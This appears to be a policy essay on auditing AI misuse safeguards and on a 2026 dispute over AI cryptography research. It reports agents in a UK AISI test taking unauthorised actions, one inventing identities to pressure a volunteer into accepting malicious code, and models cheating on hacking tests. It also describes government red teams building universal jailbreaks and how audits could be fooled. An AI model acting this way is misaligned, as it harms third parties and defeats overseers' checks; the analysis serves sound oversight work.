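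2. Does the classifier match the threat model, catching the conversations it should and leaving the rest alone?
3. Does the safeguard hold when a skilled person attacks it?
4. Is it running on live traffic, wherever people can reach the model?
5. Does anyone act on the flags?

Strong results for one part of a safeguard can hide weaknesses in another. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations it sees, but the company runs it on only 60% of traffic and staff act on 80% of the correct flags. The company would then act on 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 46%, of dangerous conversations, while an auditor who tested only the classifier would report that it catches 95%.

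No single kind of checker is well placed to answer everything:

| Question | Developer's own staff | Weapons agency, such as the NNSA | Government red team, such as CAISI or the UK AISI | Private auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right threat model? | Partly | Yes, in its own field | Partly | Partly, where the facts are public |
| Classifier matches it? | Yes, but with a stake in the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, with prompts from experts |
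| Holds under attack? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, if skilled enough |
| Running on live traffic? | Yes, but with a stake in the result | No | Only for its own test accounts | Yes, with access to logs |
| Flags acted on? | Yes, but with a stake in the result | No | No | Yes, with access to case files |

The NNSA checked the test labels for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which provided an outside assessment of whether the classifier matched its threat model. Only Anthropic has said that the classifier is running on real conversations and working well there.

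The last two questions cover people's work as well as software. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its staff manually vet the users who get a model without output classifiers, looking at each organisation's legitimacy and information security. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. An outsider could not tell whether staff do this well by prompting the model. An auditor would have to read the vetting files and find out what happened after each warning.

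### Why testers want models without safeguards

Government testers do two different jobs. They measure what a model can do, and for this developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. They also test the safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get past them.

Suppose testers put 100 dangerous questions to a model, and it gives useful answers to 60 of them without safeguards and to 3 with safeguards. The safeguards have 60 useful answers to block, and 3 get through. Another model might know so little that it gives 3 useful answers with or without safeguards. The two models look equally safe with safeguards on, but only the first would be dangerous if someone stole its weights.

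Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that testers could develop an attack on an unguarded version of a model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. The unguarded version also gave them a standard for scoring harmful answers, which matters because a jailbreak may get a model to answer but make the answer worse.

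So a company's statement that the government tested its model could refer to either job. NIST did not say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations tested safeguards.

### The 2025 attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of government testers attacking their safeguards. The fullest test of a misuse safeguard was the UK AISI's work on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, which began in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

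- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards;
- versions of the models with some protections removed;
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations;
- the ability to have particular safeguards switched off, so that they could test the others separately.

The UK AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks. After OpenAI fixed what they found, the testers attacked again, and the two teams met about once a week. The UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. It also tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks the UK AISI had found.

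By the end, the UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still get past them, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably notice a real attacker and that the company would eventually ban the account. But it had switched off its banning system to let the testers work faster, so the exercise did not test whether anyone would act on the flags in time.

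CAISI's main contribution in OpenAI's account was to help protect users from attackers, rather than to test the safeguards that stop users from harming others. Its testers found two unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and computers on a person's behalf. They first thought that an attacker could not exploit either one, but then combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This work is good evidence of CAISI's skill but provides little evidence about OpenAI's misuse safeguards.

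Both government bodies attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually, but one was serious enough that the company redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences when it published its account of the testing.

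Anthropic gave the testers the design of its safeguards, its list of known vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and the classifiers' live scores, none of which a real attacker would have. This access helps testers find more vulnerabilities in less time, so their successes overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. If they fail even with this access, that is strong evidence that the safeguard is good.

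Neither company published success rates from before and after the repairs, or a list of what remained unfixed. The government testers added little: the UK's AI Security Institute welcomed the companies' posts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and referred readers to them for details, and NIST (2025) did the same for CAISI two weeks later. The public account of the government tests therefore comes mostly from the companies. There is a good reason to withhold the methods, but that reason does not apply to the number of serious weaknesses found and repaired.

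### What testers found in 2026

UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (December 2025) reported that the UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though safeguards were improving and were better at some companies than at others. In February 2026, the institute described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

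That spring, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the set that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

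Six hours is not long, though the testers were experts and a less skilled criminal would need more time. The missing check on the repair is a bigger concern, because a repair can fail or open a new gap. The test also could not show whether OpenAI was worried about the right things, since OpenAI wrote the list of malicious requests.

Claude Fable 5 did much better in June. Anthropic says testers including the UK AISI found no universal jailbreak before its launch. Safeguards on models released within weeks of each other can evidently differ greatly, so customers and governments have reason to want results for each model.

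### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 gives private auditors a formal role. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover risks such as hacking, biology and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
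2. An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord does not specify who may serve as an auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. PYMNTS notes that the accord also carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting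 responsibility" for safety.

Under the accord, the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a developer meant to run a classifier on a tenth of its traffic and did so, the control would pass. An auditor could complete this assignment without checking whether the threat model was right.

The accord also covers misuse less than the word "safety" might suggest. It followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, and much of its wording concerns models behaving unexpectedly. A company could reasonably count a classifier that catches people seeking weapons as one of the controls, but the accord does not require it to. The accord does not mention nuclear weapons, although its list of risks is only illustrative.

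On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed that by the end of the year each should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

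The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. An auditor who starts early can point out that a draft standard is vague, but an auditor who ends up writing the standard would be checking their own work. The accord would be more useful if the signatories agreed on one set of questions for all the auditors and published which questions each auditor had answered.

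### Graded audits

The most developed proposal for private auditing, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out eight months before the accord. It sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" that would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, also founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

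Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At higher levels they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including how it protects its weights and makes safety decisions. An auditor at the top level could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, for technical and organisational reasons.

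For a nuclear classifier, an auditor at the lowest level might read the company's documents and try out the classifier. With more access, the auditor could search the company's logs to see how often the classifier ran. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need proof that the logs were complete and that nobody had changed the settings for the audit.

Brundage calls the last difficulty the "Volkswagen problem" in a Lawfare conversation (Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026)). For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly apply its strictest safeguards only to accounts it knew belonged to auditors. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but an audit that could not detect it would do little to reassure someone who distrusts the company.

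Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Companies change their models, classifiers and settings often, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change quickly, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. GPT-5.5 shows why this is needed, since OpenAI changed its safeguards after the UK AISI had broken them.

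Payment is a harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who gives it bad news. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also want researchers to explore other ways of paying for audits. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies, could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. It would be a non-profit body, and the government would approve its standards.

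These measures would make a biased audit less likely but would take years to establish. The accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors by the end of December. Companies that want people to believe the results could adopt the disclosure rules and fixed-term contracts now, without waiting for an accreditation body.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the best-known American law on frontier AI safety, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not require an audit. The framework must explain how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and test its protections. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but it can comply by saying that none did.

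California's SB 53 helps auditors because it forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that published a wrong figure for the share of conversations its nuclear classifier covers would risk a fine. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed weaknesses in SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, and presented independent auditing as the way to address them.

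The European Union asks for more through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess those models for systemic risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and large cyberattacks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator early enough and cannot find one. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's underlying duties.

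Several leading American developers signed the code, though Meta refused. The code requires developers to have outside evaluators test their models, but those evaluators don't have to check whether staff act on flags. European evaluators generally lack access to American nuclear secrets, so someone else would have to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapon design.

### Secrets or publication

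Supporters of government testing argue that no private auditor can match the government's intelligence and secure facilities, a point that OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also makes. Brundage and colleagues reply that relying entirely on governments would mean depending on their technical skill, capacity and speed. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year lends some support to their concern.

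An agency may have to keep even a reassuring result secret, but an auditor can publish. Accountants, for example, publish opinions on companies whose private books they have read. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI developers, with a redacted report for the public and the full version for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

This advantage is smaller in practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outside assessors now usually work under private contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what gets published. An auditor whose contract forbids publication is no more open than an agency. The accord could have fixed this by requiring a public summary.

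The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because secret knowledge matters mainly for two of the five questions. A weapons scientist has to judge whether the threat model is right, and has to supply or approve the prompts that test whether the classifier matches it. An auditor with access to the company's logs can check whether the classifier is running and whether anyone acts on its flags without needing a security clearance.

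The two kinds of checker could therefore share one test. NNSA staff would write 100 concerning prompts that they could lawfully share, and the auditor would send them through ordinary accounts at unannounced times, so the developer would not know which accounts to treat specially. The auditor would then look up those conversations in the company's logs. If the classifier is known to catch 95% of such prompts and the auditor finds 57 flags, it is probably running on about 60% of traffic, since 0.95 × 0.60 is 0.57. With 100 prompts, the true share could be from about 50% to 70%, which is precise enough to reveal a large gap in coverage. For each flag, the auditor could also see how long staff took to respond and what they did.

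The auditor could publish the coverage figure and response times without revealing any prompt, and the NNSA would not have to confirm any secret. But the test would miss routes that the public cannot use, such as the contractor conversations that Anthropic ran with its biological filters off. The auditor would also need a list of every route to the model and a way to confirm that the list was complete.

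### Who checks the agency?

Testers make mistakes too, and the clearest example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. To find out the most the agents could do, the institute had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

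Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. The institute contained the incident within an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real harm.

Removing safeguards for a test therefore creates its own danger, which is a reason to limit how many bodies receive unguarded models. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute deserves credit for telling the public, because outsiders might never learn of the same accident at an agency that publishes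 nothing.

An agency's results can also be wrong. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, and that giving an agent more computing power changes how capable it appears. An agency that gave an agent too little computing power might therefore judge a dangerous model harmless. Outsiders could not catch the error under the June order, because its benchmark is secret.

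A second tester could catch some of these mistakes. The UK AISI and CAISI have tested models together, and if their results differed, both would know that something was wrong. But the British institute depends on access that others can withdraw. Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until American tests were complete. The next month, a British minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

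Medical laboratories check their accuracy by testing samples whose contents an outside body knows. A developer could check government testers in a similar way by giving them two versions of a model, one with a deliberately weakened safeguard, without saying which was which. An inspector with a security clearance could oversee the exercise and publish only how often the testers identified the weakened version. If they did no better than chance, their approval of any other model would be weak evidence that its safeguards work.

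## Can an intelligence agency be a neutral judge? The 2026 cryptography dispute

Even a skilled tester may have a stake in what a test finds. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones and reads foreign messages. A software company usually wants to repair flaws in its product. When the NSA learns of one, it can help with the repair, which protects everyone who uses the product, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it against other countries. This choice is especially hard in cryptography, because Americans and their adversaries often use the same ciphers, so strengthening a cipher protects both.

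The government makes such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from several departments decide together whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret, and the NSA runs the secretariat. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. But that percentage doesn't reflect how useful each flaw was, so the agency could have kept the most useful ones.

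### Two precedents

Much of cryptographers' distrust of the NSA goes back to one standard. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted and that relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. A year later Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them, and could use it with about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict the rest. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST told people to stop using the generator and dropped it the following year. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code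 in its firewalls, and Stephen Checkoway and colleagues later showed that an intruder had replaced one of the points in the firewalls' version of Dual_EC_DRBG, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

An earlier episode went better for the public, at least in part. When IBM designed DES, the American standard cipher from the 1970s, its staff discovered a powerful new attack on ciphers and hardened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and one of IBM's designers then confirmed the story. The secrecy had left DES users protected, but some other designers, unaware of the attack, built ciphers that it broke. The NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every key in turn.

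Anthropic and OpenAI are now in roughly IBM's position with the encryption weaknesses they found.

### The events of 2026

Most of the encryption that lets two computers agree on a secret key over the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers or solving a problem about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could do both, so NIST has standardised replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

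The dispute involves two sets of findings that are easy to confuse. One set concerns the older encryption that most of the internet still uses, and Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping those findings secret. The other concerns the lattice problems behind that encryption's replacements, and Anthropic published that set.

The secret findings came out of work that the companies had been discussing with the NSA and CAISI since the summer. VandeHei reports that Google also took part in those discussions, to a lesser extent. Word had begun to spread by late November. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* begins its timeline on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were sitting on cryptographic bombshells. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's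 paper, posted its title in scrambled form. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning.

Anthropic published four papers that evening, 30 November. The main result was a method for solving some of the lattice problems faster than before on a quantum computer, but only for keys far longer than anyone uses. The company had already shown drafts to the government and to outside cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which more than 20 cryptographers had formed over the weekend, published its own assessment the same day. The group concluded that the attack fell far short of compromising the new standards, and advised people to keep switching to them because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems.

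On the same day, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

The NSA issued its warning on 2 December. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), it addressed the owners, operators and vendors of national-security systems, who were already required to buy quantum-resistant products from 1 January. In a separate statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that they promised to engage more with AI developers, cloud providers and chip companies.

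The NSA did not say which systems the AI companies' discoveries affected, and early coverage reported its warning alongside Anthropic's lattice papers. A reader who thought the NSA was worried about lattices might have put off adopting ML-KEM, the remedy the NSA was recommending. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, had already predicted from the rumours that people would move away from lattice-based signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up the confusion three days later by saying that the government had been referring to their unpublished findings and that these did not affect the new standards.

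The request for a pause became public on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times account, which said the NSA had asked both companies to halt their work and confine anything further to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours began. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering permanent rules and that Google had also paused its research.

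The evidence for these events varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| The companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use and told the government | Joint statement by both companies, and the NSA's announcement | Yes |
| There is a new and valid discovery | Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Yes |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Both companies and the American and British agencies | Yes |
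| OpenAI restricted its own researchers | An internal message that The Information reviewed | No |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in several news reports | No |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | No |
| The NSA has drafted new rules | The same two people | No |
| The NSA has used the weaknesses itself | None | No |

Whitehouse's confirmation is not fully independent, because his centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency and one of the NSA's closest partners. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and treats this as independent support for the NSA. No cryptographer outside the companies and the agencies has publicly confirmed the secret findings.

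### What the companies agreed to stop

Accounts differ on when the pause started, how much it covered and whether every company complied. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to The Block, and the sources said Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. AFP wrote that the joint statement of 5 December "appeared to confirm" that the companies were still testing encryption.

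In the joint statement, the companies neither announce nor deny a pause. They say that they test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. A company could say both while most of its cryptography research was on hold. The companies also issued the statement in coordination with the government, according to Caputo and colleagues, so the fact that it doesn't mention a pause is weak evidence either way.

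The most detailed account of a restriction concerns OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that staff may not ask the models cryptography questions or use them for their own open-ended research, but that some work continues on a "need to know" basis. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", so OpenAI had its own reason for the restriction, regardless of what the NSA asked.

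These accounts can all be true if the companies stopped letting researchers search freely for new attacks but kept testing each new model, with a small team doing the sensitive work. That would also explain how Anthropic could publish four cryptography papers during a pause, since it had finished them and shared drafts beforehand.

### A working early-warning system

On the favourable reading, the companies' reports let the government warn everyone in time.

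The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple way to show why timing matters. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too soon. Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 10 years, needs 4 years to change its systems, and uses encryption that will last 12. Records made after the second year will still be sensitive when the encryption fails, and the hospital won't switch until the end of the fourth, so it will expose two years of records. If the government waits six months to warn the hospital, it will expose two and a half years of records.

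The NSA gave something up by issuing the warning, since foreign governments can read it and upgrade too. An agency that cared only about codebreaking would not have issued it. VandeHei also reports that all three companies saw the warning as good news.

But upgrading protects only future messages. The NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later, and it could do the same with theirs. It could sincerely urge everyone to switch and still use the weaknesses to read messages it has already recorded. There is no public evidence that it is doing this, but an agency that was might issue the same warning.

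The timing of the warning is also inconclusive. It came a week after the rumours started, so the NSA may have planned it or may have had little choice. The companies have said they will not publish exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long the government waited.

### Secret control of research

Critics see an intelligence agency deciding in private who may study the mathematics that protects everyone. The pause partly supports this view, and the draft rules Reuters described would support it further. Those rules would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

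The first look raises the conflict of interest most directly. While it lasted, the agency that benefits from a weakness would know about it and the people who rely on the cipher would not. Anthropic's attack on HAWK in July shows how much this could matter, because the signature scheme was still only a candidate for standardisation. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted at the time, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is choosing its new standards now.

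Under a first-look rule, the NSA would learn of the next weakness like HAWK's before the public did. If it said nothing while NIST adopted the flawed scheme, the result would resemble Dual_EC_DRBG, except that the NSA would not have had to design the weakness.

Clearances would keep many foreign researchers out of the work. Clearance holders must also submit related writing for government review before publishing it, and they can lose their jobs if the government withdraws their clearance. This would make it hard for them to say publicly that the NSA was keeping a flaw secret.

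The companies have already started on the second proposal by adding safeguards that stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will hamper independent cryptographers as well as criminals. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to share more, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they made. If a leading model has used a great deal of computing power to attack ML-KEM without success, people have more reason to trust ML-KEM, and an attacker learns little except which approaches to avoid. A rule that covered all sensitive cryptography work could easily suppress results like this along with the dangerous ones.

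### Caution in disclosure and caution in discovery

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, usefully separates disclosure from discovery. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers. She accepts that people who find a threat to systems in use should be careful about how they disclose it, particularly when others need time to respond, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but many cryptographers without that interest would say the same.

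By her standard, the companies are right to withhold their methods, but the reported pause is a mistake. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades attacking it in the open. A small team working with the NSA might find just as many weaknesses, but it could not give people the same confidence, because outsiders could not see what it had tried.

Christopher Soghoian argues that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics, which calls into question whether a pause can work at all. Such monopolies have sometimes lasted for years, however. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, worked out the essentials of RSA encryption in 1973, four years before three researchers at MIT published it. IBM's attack stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. The lead in 2026 is probably much shorter, since Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within a few months,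 though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

The best reply to both of them is the fear of Chinese theft, since a thief would not need to wait four years. That fear is a better reason to pause work on a working attack than to pause the search for further weaknesses. The companies have not turned their progress into a working attack, so there is none to steal, and pausing before that step protects the public from theft with little loss of knowledge. Pausing the search does nothing to protect the findings that already exist, and it leaves the remaining weaknesses for someone else to find first.

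The risk of theft does not favour giving the NSA a first look either. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had obtained from the agency. One of them exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had known about and kept secret. Attackers used that tool in the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, which forced British hospitals to turn patients away. The companies' security may be worse than the NSA's, but storing a finding in more places gives thieves more targets.

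### The NSA as a user of the models

The NSA also uses the models, so its interest goes beyond the weaknesses they find. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview while the Pentagon, which oversees it, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that about 40 organisations then had access and that Anthropic had named only 12 of them. One source said the NSA was among the rest. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model. Other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems for flaws, but it can also find flaws in other people's systems.

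Under the June 2026 order, the NSA also decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered. It is normal for a government to restrict something it uses itself, such as explosives, but the NSA could benefit as a user from its decisions as a judge. If it finds that a model needs a longer review, the NSA has the model in the meantime and fewer others do. Outsiders, and perhaps the officials themselves, would find it hard to tell how much this had affected a decision.

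In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and, as DiMolfetta reported, would not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme. Wanting every model makes sense for a tester, because a dangerous one might come from a company that stayed out, but it makes equal sense for an agency that breaks into networks. A published limit on what the NSA may do with models it receives for testing would distinguish the two purposes, but none has been published.

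### Why the NNSA has less of a conflict

The NNSA also has an offensive role, since it maintains the country's nuclear warheads, but it gains nothing when Claude's nuclear safeguards fail. Its own weapon designs are far better than any a chatbot could give it, and anyone who gets such help from a model makes the agency's nonproliferation work harder. Anthropic and the NNSA therefore want the same thing from the classifier. A new attack on a cipher, by contrast, may give the NSA a capability it lacked, and the attack is more useful to the NSA when fewer people know about it.

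The NNSA's interests still differ from a developer's in one respect. People would blame the NNSA if a model helped a bomb maker, but it loses little if a model refuses a physics student, so it probably prefers a classifier that flags too much. Anthropic can correct for this because it sees the false alarms and has the final say on what to flag. A biased NSA would most likely stay silent about a weakness, and a developer has no way to notice what an agency has left out.

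This makes the source of the advice matter as much as its quality. Developers can fairly safely trust the NSA when it warns that something is dangerous, since it has little reason to invent weaknesses in American systems. They should be more careful when it says a cipher is sound or a finding can wait.

### Separating the roles

The most thorough solution is to split the agency. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016, then created a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. One reason for the merger was that defenders learn a lot from working next to attackers. Britain accepts the same trade-off by keeping its cyber security centre inside GCHQ. A split would reduce the conflict of interest but might also make the advice worse.

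Giving the decision to a civilian body, as several proposals for public rules would do, does not solve the problem either if that body lacks expertise. NIST is a civilian body, but it relied too much on the NSA's advice when it published Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014, outside reviewers told it to build up its own cryptographic staff. CAISI would be in the same position today if it had to ask the NSA whether an attack on a cipher was serious.

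A simpler change would be for a company that finds a weakness to report it to the NSA, CISA, NIST's cryptographers and a few outside experts on the same day, so that the NSA doesn't hear first. Outsiders can assess a finding over a weekend, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group has done, although it worked with papers that were safe to publish. Experts would need clearances to see secret findings, and the risk of theft would rise because more people would know them. But the NSA could not withhold a weakness without others knowing and being able to object.

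The government could also set a deadline for each part of a disclosure. It could warn people to replace a system within, say, 90 days of the company's report, and keep the method of attack secret until most people had switched, which might take years. If the NSA wanted to delay a warning, it would have to persuade the officials in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and another agency would run the secretariat. An inspector general could publish the number of days between each report and the warning. This would reveal nothing about the attack, and after several cases people could see whether the government was quick to warn them.

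Models the NSA receives for testing need a different rule. Reports of the framework suggest that the government already logs access to a model under review. An inspector could compare those logs with the test plan, check that the agency's hackers had not used the model, and confirm that the testers gave up their access afterwards. Testers could still remember flaws the model had found, so those flaws should also go to the software's maker by a deadline.

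The NSA could make any request to pause research in writing, with a stated scope and expiry date, and send a copy to the congressional intelligence committees. The companies would then know whether they were free to refuse, and the NSA would have to give its reasons again to extend the pause.
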